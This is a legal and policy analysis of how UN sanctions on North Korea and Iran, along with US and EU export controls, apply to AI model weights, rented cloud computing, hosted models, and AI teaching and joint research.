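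North Korean students in Italy and Romania changed subjects because of the binding teaching ban. But Dubna, the Indian center and the astronautical federation had all cut back their ties in 2015, when the teaching ban was still only a request. The Indian center and the federation did so while the panel was asking questions. This suggests that a letter from investigators can influence an institution that cares about its reputation, even if the underlying rule isn't binding.

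The pandemic explains at least part of any drop in travel after January 2020. The UN Panel of Experts reported in 2021 that North Korea's border controls had "severely limited" the movement of people. Students who could not leave the country could not study in Harbin or Bucharest. Closed borders do much less to stop co-authors from sending each other data.

Politics best explains the rise in cooperation since 2024. The wording of the bans has not changed, but Russia now wants North Korean weapons and workers, and its universities are openly signing agreements. If the bans had been the main constraint, cooperation should have stayed low after the borders reopened. The bans seem to have worked where the host government already wanted to comply.

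### Whether the weapons program slowed

North Korea's nuclear tests grew larger as the Council added bans. The magnitudes below come from the international organization that monitors nuclear tests, as quoted by the UN Panel of Experts.

| Nuclear test | Seismic magnitude | Bans on knowledge in force at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.08 | None |
| May 2009 | 4.51 | Technical-assistance ban |
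| February 2013 | 4.92 | The same, plus the request not to teach |
| January 2016 | 4.82 | The same |
| September 2016 | 5.10 | Technical-assistance ban and binding teaching ban |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | All three bans |

North Korea's 2017 nuclear test shook the ground about nine times as strongly as the one a year earlier. Two governments estimated its yield at more than 100 kilotons. That year North Korea also launched 20 ballistic missiles, including three intercontinental ones. In his New Year's address for 2018, Kim Jong Un credited this progress partly to "prioritizing science".

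None of this suggests that the program lacked knowledge. NK Pro's *How sanctions failed to stop North Korea from developing dangerous weapons tech* reached a similar conclusion about the sanctions as a whole, based on one of the panel's later reports. But the 2017 tests are poor evidence of whether the 2016 bans worked, because training takes years to affect a weapon. Paek Chang-Ho took his course in India about thirteen years before the launch he was sanctioned for. If the Italian institutes kept a future warhead designer out of advanced physics in 2016, the effect might not be visible until around 2030.

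The tests are better evidence about the technical-assistance ban, which had been in force for eleven years by the end of 2017. The ban did not keep North Korea from getting the new engine, which the panel called a "step-change" after the unreliable engine of an earlier missile. Either someone broke the ban or North Korean engineers built the engine without foreign help.

North Korea had also acquired foreign missiles before any ban existed. According to one government, it bought a Soviet submarine missile, the R-27, in the 1990s and later reverse-engineered it. One of its short-range missiles was based on a Soviet model that it got from Syria in 1996. Restrictions on foreign teaching could not stop its engineers from learning from these missiles at home.

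The remaining weak point in 2017 was re-entry into the atmosphere. The UN Panel of Experts thought North Korea had probably not yet shown that a warhead on its intercontinental missiles could survive it, and the re-entry vehicle in the November test reportedly failed. Foreign expertise might have helped, so the bans may have slowed the program, but there is no direct evidence that they did. By January 2022 North Korea had tested what the panel described as a maneuverable re-entry vehicle and a possible hypersonic gliding warhead, while its borders were still largely closed and all three bans were in force.

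## Whether the bans could cover AI model weights

A trained AI model could bring technical knowledge into a weapons program without a foreign teacher or a visiting engineer. A model's weights are the many internal numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export-control rule, explains that weights are valuable because a model's basic design and supporting code are often public or easier to reconstruct. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, and can remove the developer's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user can.

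Weights can reach Iran or North Korea in several ways. If the developer publishes them, as with open-weight models, anyone can download them. If the developer keeps them secret, a hacker or an employee can steal a copy and send it anywhere within minutes. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers, a method called distillation.

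No UN sanctions resolution on Iran or North Korea mentions model weights, so a ban on sending them would have to come from more general wording.

### A weights file under the current wording

A weights file is a table of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, so it is not "software" on a strict reading of the supplier governments' lists. Developers usually distribute weights with the code that runs them, and that package fits the definition better.

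"Technology" is a more natural label for the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called weights the cleanest fit for American export controls because they are "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise concluded that giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. Weights fit the UN lists less easily, because technology on those lists must be specific to a listed item. A general model may have learned a good deal about centrifuge rotors from textbooks, but it uses the same weights for unrelated tasks such as translating recipes, so it is hard to call the whole file specific to centrifuges.

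The definition of technical data includes "models", along with diagrams and formulae. A lawyer could argue that this word covers AI model weights, but it only describes a form that technical data can take, and the weights would still lack the required link to a listed item.

The catch-all clause in paragraph 4(b) of resolution 1737 is a better basis for controlling a general-purpose model. An official would have to find that the model's weights could contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear or missile work, but would not have to decide whether the weights are software or technology.

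A finding that model weights fall under paragraph 4(b) could be hard to justify. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that advanced models could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction, but its detailed example was a model that helps non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, which paragraph 4(b) does not cover. A government would need separate evidence that a model helps with centrifuges or missiles, such as tests in which engineers solved relevant problems faster with it. The catch-all provision on North Korea in resolution 2270 also covers other weapons of mass destruction.

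Most open-weight models probably qualify for the public-domain exemption, but some licenses restrict who may use or share the weights. A license that forbids sharing with sanctioned countries could keep the weights subject to the controls because it restricts further distribution. The developer could reply that such terms rest on copyright, and that copyright restrictions do not affect the exemption under the lists.

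The catch-all clause has no exemption for published items, so a government could decide that a published model would help Iran's missile program and order websites on its territory to block Iranian downloads. The order would be lawful, but it would achieve little if servers in other countries offered the same file.

Theft is a larger gap. States must prevent the "supply, sale or transfer" of prohibited items, and a thief who sends weights to Tehran is clearly making a transfer. But the Council did not require states to make developers protect their weights. A company that left its weights on a poorly secured server would not be supplying Iran, and its government could argue that its only duty was to ban such transfers.

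Distillation is even harder to bring under the bans, because the original weights never move. Under American rules, releasing a program's machine-readable form to a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the human-readable code from it. A Harvard Law Review piece similarly argued that access to a model should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled. The UN wording covers "indirect" transfers, but that word more naturally describes a sale through a middleman than the training of a new model. If someone sent the new model's weights to Iran, a state could still apply the catch-all to them.

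### Three files compared

The result depends heavily on which file someone sends.

| File | On the UN lists? | Could the catch-all cover it? | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| General open-weight model | Probably not | Yes, if a state makes the finding | Already public, so blocking one source achieves little |
| Closed frontier model | Probably not | Yes, and this is the strongest use of the clause | Would end most practical control |
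| Model tuned for missile simulation | Probably yes | Yes, if the lists do not already cover it | Would exempt it under the missile list, but not clearly under resolution 1929 |

The missile list covers software specially designed to simulate listed missile systems. If engineers tuned a model on flight-test data to predict how a re-entry vehicle heats up, its weights and code together would probably fall under the list. The weights alone could count as technical data, since the engineers trained them for one listed use. For Iran, the missile clause in resolution 1929, which does not depend on a list, would probably apply too.

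The public-domain exemption might, perversely, take the missile model off the missile list if someone posted it for the whole world, even though emailing it to a laboratory in Pyongyang would breach the ban. In practice, secrecy laws would usually stop a defense contractor from posting it. But North Korean engineers could download a general model and tune it on their own test data without anything controlled crossing a border.

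The closed frontier model is the hardest case because, although it may be much more capable than the missile model, it has no single purpose that ties it to a listed item. A government would have to use the catch-all, and the government best placed to judge the model would often be the one whose company had built it.

### The American control on closed weights

The United States has gone furthest in putting weights on a control list. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The bureau called AI models "software programs" but put their weights in the technology part of its list.

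The bureau used training computation as a stand-in for ability, because models trained with more computation generally perform better. It did not restrict smaller models, because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It acknowledged that better measures of ability might appear.

An exporter needed a license for every destination. Officials would presume approval for eighteen partner countries and territories, including Germany and Japan, and denial for almost everywhere else. Iran and North Korea came under an additional anti-terrorism control. The entry also applied to models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American rules, so a French company could have needed an American license to send its own model to Brazil.

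The bureau exempted open weights. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a weaker model. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described open models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones.

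If someone retrained an open model and kept the new weights secret, the bureau still exempted them as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵.

These rules would have missed the missile model in the table if its engineers had started from an open model, because tuning an open model normally takes far less computation. Other American controls on missile technology could still have applied. 4E091's computation threshold covers a powerful model with no weapons purpose but not a small specialized one, while the UN lists do the reverse.

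Distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a frontier model's answers, was another gap. The bureau counted the operations used in all training, including later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate training data. If gathering the frontier model's answers qualified as data collection, it would not count toward the threshold, and the rival's model could stay below 10²⁶ operations and need no license under 4E091.

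### What happened to 4E091

Nobody had to comply with the control. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to do so, but the law firm Pillsbury reports that on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to withdraw and replace the whole rule. Jeffery Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

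The rule's text remained in the regulations for eighteen months after May 2025, the date commentators often give for its repeal. The department sent another rule, meant to rescind parts of the original, to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew the new rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

In the meantime the department found another way to control particular models. On 12 June 2026 it sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or release them to foreign nationals. The department can send such a letter to one company without first making a general rule. Most of the dispute was about use of the models over the internet, but the letter also covered "sending or taking" them abroad, which plainly describes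 emailing their weights. The department later dropped the license requirement for exports of Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, according to Tech Policy Press.

4E091 formally ended on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed the entry along with most of the January 2025 framework. The new rule controls advanced chips and the data centers that use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipping chips. The United States therefore no longer has a list entry for the weights of general AI models, though it can still control a particular model by letter.

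During the Biden administration, CEPA, a Washington research group, reported that the European Commission was finalizing a risk assessment to decide whether to impose export controls on AI. Such an assessment comes well before a listing, and neither the EU nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agrees on export lists for arms and dual-use goods, is known to have listed model weights. An EU government that wanted to stop a shipment of general-purpose weights would probably have to rely on a catch-all control on unlisted items.

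Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models for a different purpose, to retaliate for the alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", Lawfare reported, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad limits on open models. These proposals would protect American companies from imitation but do little to keep a model away from a weapons program, since Iran could still download the Chinese files from servers elsewhere.

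### What new wording would need

The Council or its two sanctions committees could add model weights to the item lists without rewriting the bans. But any committee member can block an addition, and Russia and China reject the Iran measures altogether, so an addition is unlikely soon.

A duty to protect weights would probably need a new resolution. The following is a hypothetical clause for North Korea:

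> All Member States shall prevent the transfer to the DPRK, from their territories or by their nationals, of the learned parameters of any AI model that:
>
> (a) its developer has trained or adapted for work on nuclear weapons or their delivery systems; or
>
> (b) exceeds a capability level that the Committee sets and reviews every 12 months, unless the developer has lawfully published the parameters.
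>
> This includes parameters that anyone produces by retraining or compressing such a model, or by training another model on its outputs, if the resulting model still meets (a) or (b). Member States shall require developers to secure these parameters against theft.

"Learned parameters" follows the American definition, which covered any value a model learns in training. The term avoids the argument over software and technology and leaves out the model's design and code, which are often public anyway.

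The clause needs two tests because neither alone would cover both the missile model and the frontier model. The first depends on purpose, so even a small model could meet it. The second depends on capability, which is closer to the risk than computation is. But capability is harder to measure, because two laboratories can disagree about what a model can do, whereas a developer knows how much computation it used. The committee could use computation to decide which models to test and then rely on the results.

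The rule on derived models would be hard to enforce against distillation. A retrained model's weights usually resemble its parent's closely enough for an investigator to link the two by comparing them. A distilled model is trained on the parent's outputs, so it may have a different design and none of the parent's weights. Investigators would need the original developer's records to see who had sent the parent model a suspicious number of queries.

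The January 2025 rule set detailed security conditions for data centers abroad that held controlled weights. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, vet staff who had unescorted access, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a well-defined interface. A UN security duty would also have to cover the developer's own country, where a thief is most likely to find the first copy.

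National law could still make it hard to apply the bans to model weights. The Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and one company has already made this argument in a lawsuit over the June 2026 letter. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

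### Files that are already public

The main objection to any such ban is that nobody can recall a published file. If the Council banned the transfer of an open model to North Korea, every copy on a foreign server or private laptop would still work. Özcan and colleagues add that users can bypass open models' safeguards, for instance by retraining the models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

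Before a model is released, a government can require its developer to test it, and can forbid publication if the model gives substantial help with weapons design. This would not affect weights that had already been released, but a weapons program limited to them would fall behind as better models appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for controlling closed weights, arguing that slower diffusion would leave time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards.

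A developer cannot publish model weights for everyone except North Korea, so a sanction aimed at that country would limit what anyone in the world could download, including the universities and small companies that rely on open models. Just Security argued that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access without doing much about foreign risks. Such a restriction is easy to justify for a model tuned to simulate warheads, which has few civilian users, but much harder to justify for a general model that is only modestly useful for missile work.

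A pre-release rule would also have to bind every country with capable developers, because withholding a model's weights in California would do little to limit North Korea if a laboratory elsewhere published an equally capable model. The Security Council is better placed than any single government to impose such a rule, since its decisions bind all UN members. But China, whose developers publish many of the leading open models, could veto it.

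American policy is currently moving away from restricting model weights. Open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt even from the government's voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

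## Whether they could cover cloud computing and hosted AI models

A customer in Pyongyang could use a powerful computer in a data center abroad by sending in data or a question and receiving only the results. Sanctions can apply to a processor that someone ships or a weights file that someone emails. With remote access, nothing on a control list has to cross a border, so a ban would have to apply to the service.

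Paragraph 8(c) of resolution 1718 covers "technical training, advice, services or assistance" to North Korea, and paragraph 6 of resolution 1737 covers "other services" to Iran. But both apply only to services related to prohibited items, and a rented processor can be used for many other things. Resolution 2397 bars states from supplying computers to North Korea, but it does not mention giving North Koreans remote access to computers in other countries.

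### A front company rents processors

Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur secretly works for North Korea's missile program. It rents processors in a Singapore data center owned by an American company and uses them to simulate how a re-entry vehicle heats up on its way down.

The re-entry vehicle is on the missile list, but paragraph 8(c), like paragraph 6, covers help with making or using a listed item and does not mention development. If North Korea is still designing the vehicle, a lawyer could argue that the clause does not cover the simulation. However, specially designed missile-simulation software is also on the list, so if the company runs such a program, the rental is a service related to the program's *use*. If the company runs an ordinary fluid-dynamics package, which aircraft makers also use, the authorities would have to link the work to a missile that North Korea is already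 making or using.

It is also debatable whether renting out a machine is a "technical service". The phrase appears alongside training and advice, which suggests skilled work by people, such as repairs. But a broader reading that includes automated work is better, because a data center does technical work for its customers in the ordinary sense, and the Council gave no sign that it meant to exclude automation.

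Renting processors to an Iranian front company would not have to count as "technical" assistance, because paragraph 6 also covers "other services". That phrase follows financing, investment and brokering, so a lawyer might limit it to commercial help with a purchase, but renting out processors is commercial too. The words "to Iran" are harder to satisfy, because the customer on the contract is Malaysian. A government would find an Iranian customer only if it looked beyond the contract and asked who receives the results.

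The missile clause in resolution 1929 is less useful here than it was for model weights, because it covers only "technology or technical assistance", and a company that just rents out processors provides neither. But if its engineers help the customer get the simulation running, that is technical assistance.

Singapore and the United States would both have a duty to stop the North Korean rental, because paragraph 8(c) covers transfers from a state's territory and by its nationals. Neither is likely to know about it, since a simulation of a warhead looks much like a simulation of a turbine blade from the outside.

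### The same company trains a language model

If the company rents the same processors to train a general language model on books and websites, no prohibited item exists at the start, so the technical-assistance ban does not apply. To ban the rental, a government would have to use a catch-all clause, which covers items and technology but not services. It would need to find that the finished model could contribute to a weapons program, making the model a prohibited item, and then treat the rental as a service related to the model's manufacture.

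The wording allows this, but the government would have to judge a model before it exists. The training data might help, since a collection full of rocket-engine papers would suggest the model's purpose. But a data center normally has no reason to read its customers' data, and many customers would leave if it did.

The asset freeze may be a better tool here, because it depends on who the customer is, not on the model's purpose. Resolution 1718 requires states to prevent anyone from making "economic resources" available to organizations on the UN list. The Council affirmed in resolution 2270 that these include intangible assets that could be used to obtain funds, goods or services. Prepaid computing time that the holder can resell arguably qualifies.

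Resolution 1822 (2008) is a precedent for applying a freeze to online services. In it, the Council confirmed that its freeze on Al-Qaida and the Taliban covered resources used to provide internet hosting. The Council has not been as explicit about its North Korea freeze, which would also not cover a front company working for an unlisted North Korean body.

### When a model answers the question

A hosted model is an AI model that people use over the internet without having its weights. The text it returns may be more useful to a weapons program than raw computing power.

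Suppose an Iranian engineer pastes vibration readings into a hosted model to find out why a centrifuge rotor shakes at a certain speed, and the model outputs a likely cause and a repair. The same output from a consultant would be technical assistance related to the use of a prohibited item. The supplier governments' definition of technical assistance doesn't require a human adviser. The company that runs the model provides its answers, just as a company that runs a vending machine sells the drinks in it.

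The public-domain exemption would cover some answers, such as a general explanation of why rotors vibrate, which is already in textbooks. A diagnosis based on one engineer's readings is different because nobody had published it before he asked, even if the model learned everything it needed from public sources. Paragraph 6 has no such exemption of its own, so a strict government might not accept the distinction.

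The teaching ban fits hosted models less well. Suppose a North Korean student spends a year studying aerospace engineering with a model that sets exercises, corrects them and adapts the next lesson. The same course with a human tutor would be specialized training. Aerospace engineering is on the 2016 list, so the ban would cover that training even if it involved no prohibited item.

The ban covers teaching within a state's territory or "by their nationals". A model has no nationality, but states usually treat the company that operates it as a national of the country where it is incorporated. On that reading, teaching by an American company's automated tutor counts as teaching by an American national. Otherwise, a state would have to stop a lecturer from giving a course but could let a company sell the same course taught by a model, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

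It makes more sense to apply the teaching ban to a product built for courses, or to a long series of lessons, and leave isolated answers to the technical-assistance ban. A visa officer would not consider someone who looked up the formula for drag in an encyclopedia to have been taught by its publisher, and asking a model for the formula is not very different.

| Activity | Technical-assistance ban | Teaching ban |
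|---|---|---|
| Renting processors to simulate a listed missile part | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Renting processors to train a general language model | Applies only after a catch-all finding | Does not apply |
| A hosted model diagnoses a faulty centrifuge | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| A hosted model gives a long course in aerospace engineering | Applies only to help with a prohibited item | Arguably applies |

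The bans bind states, so a state has to decide whom to hold responsible when the training comes from an AI model rather than a person. One company may develop the model, another may host it, and a third may sell an app that sends users' questions to it. The company that manages the user's account can usually best check who the user is, while the developer can best train the model to refuse certain requests. A sensible law would give each company the duty it can carry out. Punishing the developer for every bad answer would be simpler, but it would make the developer liable for customers it has never dealt with.

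### What developers report

The large American developers already restrict access by country. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the places where they offer their models, and neither list includes Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. This ownership rule is closer to what a sanctions regulator needs than a location check, because it would apply to a Malaysian subsidiary whose parent is from an unsupported region.

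Both companies have also found North Korean users. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose activity resembled a known North Korean scheme to get remote jobs at foreign companies. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean operatives who had used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at large American firms. Anthropic wrote that such workers used to need years of specialized training, and that AI had removed the bottleneck of the regime's capacity to train them.

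That is about the clearest evidence that a hosted model can replace teaching the sanctions are meant to deny. But the operatives got help with ordinary programming and office English, not centrifuges. Anthropic could also see only what they asked, not how well they would have done without the model. The cases developers publish mostly concern fraud, hacking and propaganda, so they are weak evidence of how often weapons engineers try to use hosted models. An engineer who asks unremarkable questions about heat transfer gives a developer little reason to investigate.

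Developers can also screen the content of conversations. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, built a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms across millions of harmless conversations, so someone still has to review what the classifier flags.

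A content filter suits the technical-assistance ban because it screens for help with particular items, regardless of who is asking. It is much less useful for enforcing the teaching ban, which forbids giving a North Korean an ordinary aeronautics lesson that a Brazilian could lawfully take.

### American rules on rented computing

For years the United States did not treat renting remote computer access to someone abroad as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center could therefore let customers abroad use a chip remotely even if shipping it to their country required a license.

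BIS took a similar view of hosted software, finding no export if foreign users could run a program on an American server but could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Access to a hosted AI model might therefore not be an export, but the model's answer could still release controlled technology if it contained the specific information needed to make a listed part. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, with its dispute over online use, does not fit easily with the older view.

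American companies still could not rent processors to a known North Korean customer, because separate American sanctions ban the export of services to North Korea. Similar sanctions apply to Iran. The gap in the export rules mattered most for foreign companies that ran American chips in foreign data centers.

BIS narrowed the gap in two steps. On 13 May 2025 it issued a policy statement about chips that companies use to train AI models for countries under an American arms embargo, a group that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS (2025) warned that three kinds of activity may need a license:

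- sending advanced chips to a cloud provider that will train models for companies from those countries
- switching chips that a provider already holds to such training
- support or services by an American, anywhere, that may assist it

In each case the person must have "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Companies are not allowed to avoid this knowledge by refusing to look. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the statement puts cloud providers on notice about such customers, so BIS may be able to treat a provider as having known. BIS can also add a foreign company to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, even if the company broke no rule.

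The statement fits the second of the two rental cases better than the first, because it concerns training AI models and a conventional missile simulation does not involve training one. The controls BIS was interpreting cover more than AI, so the simulation might still need a license, but a provider that read only the statement could miss that.

The second step came on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips abroad, or transfer them within a foreign country, when the sender knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS justified the rule partly by citing the risk that such customers would use AI to develop more effective weapons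 of mass destruction, but it does not have to prove a weapons purpose in each case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

BIS still attached the control to the chip rather than the rental. If a data center bought its chips for harmless customers and later takes on a restricted one, the change of use can require a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. BIS gave data centers that already served restricted customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The firm considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

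"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. By a rough calculation, that many chips working at 40% of their top speed would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on weights. They could perform 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Meta needed to train its largest Llama 2 model in 2023, in less than six weeks.

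The threshold is therefore a reasonable obstacle to training a frontier model, but it barely hinders simulating a re-entry vehicle. The Kuala Lumpur company could stay far below it. BIS also adds up the computing power of data centers linked to work as one, which helps with large customers but not with a small one.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself without needing a shipment or a change of use. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), and all the votes against came from Republicans. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version (2025) the month before.

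The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the bill responds to a perceived gap in the bureau's powers, which BIS has spent fifteen years trying to clarify. If the bill became law, BIS would have firmer authority for controls on hosted models too, because querying one means accessing software remotely.

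### The European approach

The European Union has gone further than the UN by banning certain services outright. In October 2025, its nineteenth package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine barred European companies from providing AI services, high-performance computing and quantum computing to the Russian government and to companies and other bodies established in Russia. The ban covers access to AI models and to platforms for training and running them, so it applies to both rented processors and hosted models.

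A European regulator only has to show what the company provided and to whom, without connecting the service to a missile or any other listed item. This would easily settle both rental cases if the customer were openly Russian. But the ban also stops a Russian furniture maker from using a European model to answer its mail, which the UN bans on help with weapons would not do.

The ban covers the Russian state and organizations but not private individuals. A Russian student who pays for a chatbot at home is therefore outside it, and formally so is an engineer who uses a personal account. A front company in Dubai also makes enforcement harder for the regulator, although the ban extends to services that reach Russian customers indirectly.

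The EU had already done something similar for North Korea in April 2017, when it banned computer services to people and organizations in the country, which the UN resolutions did not require. Rented processing power is a computer service on any ordinary reading, and a hosted model probably is too, although lawmakers were not thinking of language models at the time. The Security Council could copy this approach with a short clause that names computing and AI services and lets the sanctions committee exempt humanitarian uses, such as a hospital's. The extra harm to civilians would be small in North Korea, where the UN already bans nearly all machinery imports, but the same clause would harm ordinary people much more in Iran, which has a large civilian technology sector.

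### Knowing who the customer is

All these rules depend on providers knowing who their customers are, but many providers know only a payment method and an email address. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. According to the National Law Review, a provider would record each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment. It would also record the IP addresses used to access or manage the account, with the date and time of each access.

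If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or exercises substantial control. The control test matters more for front companies, because a sanctioned program can control one without appearing as a shareholder. It is also much harder to apply. A provider can read a share register, but it may have to interview people or study contracts to learn who gives the orders.

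Resellers weaken these checks even when nobody is acting in bad faith. A large provider may sell capacity to a regional company, which resells it to a software firm, whose customers do the computing. The provider then has good records about the regional company but none about those customers. The 2024 proposal tried to address this by making American providers answerable for their foreign resellers' identity checks. The November 2026 rule covers "direct or indirect" access and requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

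In its May 2025 guidance, BIS also advised sellers of advanced chips to get a certificate from each customer, in which the customer names the end user and the intended use and promises not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A front company will readily sign such a promise, but the certificate is still useful afterwards because it is easier to prove that the company made a false statement than that it had a secret purpose.

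In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of chips such as the H200 to China and Macau case by case, on conditions that included recipients checking their own customers (BIS 2026). Pillsbury reports that these checks must screen for and prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese data center is therefore responsible for keeping out users such as a North Korean laboratory, and American officials will seldom be able to see how well it does so.

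In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reports will come mainly from companies that already look for misuse, so a front company has good reason to choose one that does not.

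Even a perfect identity check would not show what a customer's computation is for. A provider of bare processors can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but little else unless it inspects the customer's data. The operator of a hosted model normally handles every question and answer in readable form. If it keeps them, an investigator could read what an Iranian engineer asked about a rotor and what the model advised. Nobody can do that for the lectures that Vyacheslav Danilenko gave in the 1990s. However, keeping those records for everyone would mean storing a great many people's private conversations to find a few engineers.

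## Whether the bans could cover training and joint research in AI

The UN wording most easily covers AI when people teach it to North Koreans or do AI research with them, because neither the ban on teaching nor the suspension of scientific cooperation requires a link to a prohibited item.

### AI courses

In resolution 2270, the Security Council listed "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences" among the disciplines that states must not teach to North Koreans. It did not mention artificial intelligence, so whether the ban covers an AI course depends on how closely the course has to be "related" to simulation.

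Much of AI involves simulation closely enough to pass even a strict test. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually inside a simulated environment, so a course on the method is partly a course on simulation. Engineers also train neural networks to imitate slow physics simulations, such as those of air flowing around a warhead. A course on machine translation has much less to do with simulation, but the Council's list only gives examples, so a government would still have to ask whether the course "could contribute" to nuclear work or missiles. That standard is easy to meet, since many of the techniques students learn for processing sentences also work on flight-test data.

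The word "specialized" is the main limit on what training the bans could cover. A master's degree in machine learning is almost certainly specialized teaching, but a one-term introductory course in a bachelor's degree probably is not.

Unlike the North Korean ban, the clause on teaching Iranians is only a request and names no disciplines. It would cover a doctorate on controlling centrifuges with neural networks, but not a general master's degree in AI. National rules can be stricter. The Netherlands put the North Korean disciplines on its 2026 list for Iran, so Iranians may need an exemption to take an AI course there, although the UN did not ask for one.

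| Activity | With North Koreans | With Iranians |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory machine learning in a bachelor's degree | Probably outside the teaching ban | No restriction |
| Master's course in reinforcement learning | Banned, on the better reading | Covered by the request only if it would contribute to sensitive nuclear or missile work |
| Joint paper on translation software with a state university | Suspended until the partner's government clears it and notifies the committee | No restriction |
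| Joint paper on AI for reactor fuel with a state university | Suspended until the committee clears it | Allowed unless it amounts to help with a prohibited item |
| Advice on training a general language model | Suspended if the recipient is officially sponsored | Allowed unless a state uses the catch-all clause |

### Joint research

The suspension of scientific cooperation covers AI research on any topic with officially sponsored North Koreans. AI is not one of the fields in which the sanctions committee must approve projects, so the foreign partner's own government can usually approve one. But a project that applies AI to a problem in one of those fields may need the committee's approval.

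Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) describes how two nuclear scientists at Kim Il Sung University and their colleagues used a genetic algorithm to arrange the fuel in a pressurized-water reactor. Such an algorithm improves solutions by imitating mutation and selection. Kim found no record that the two scientists had collaborated with foreigners. If a foreign AI specialist had joined them, the work would have been nuclear science, which the specialist's own government could not have approved.

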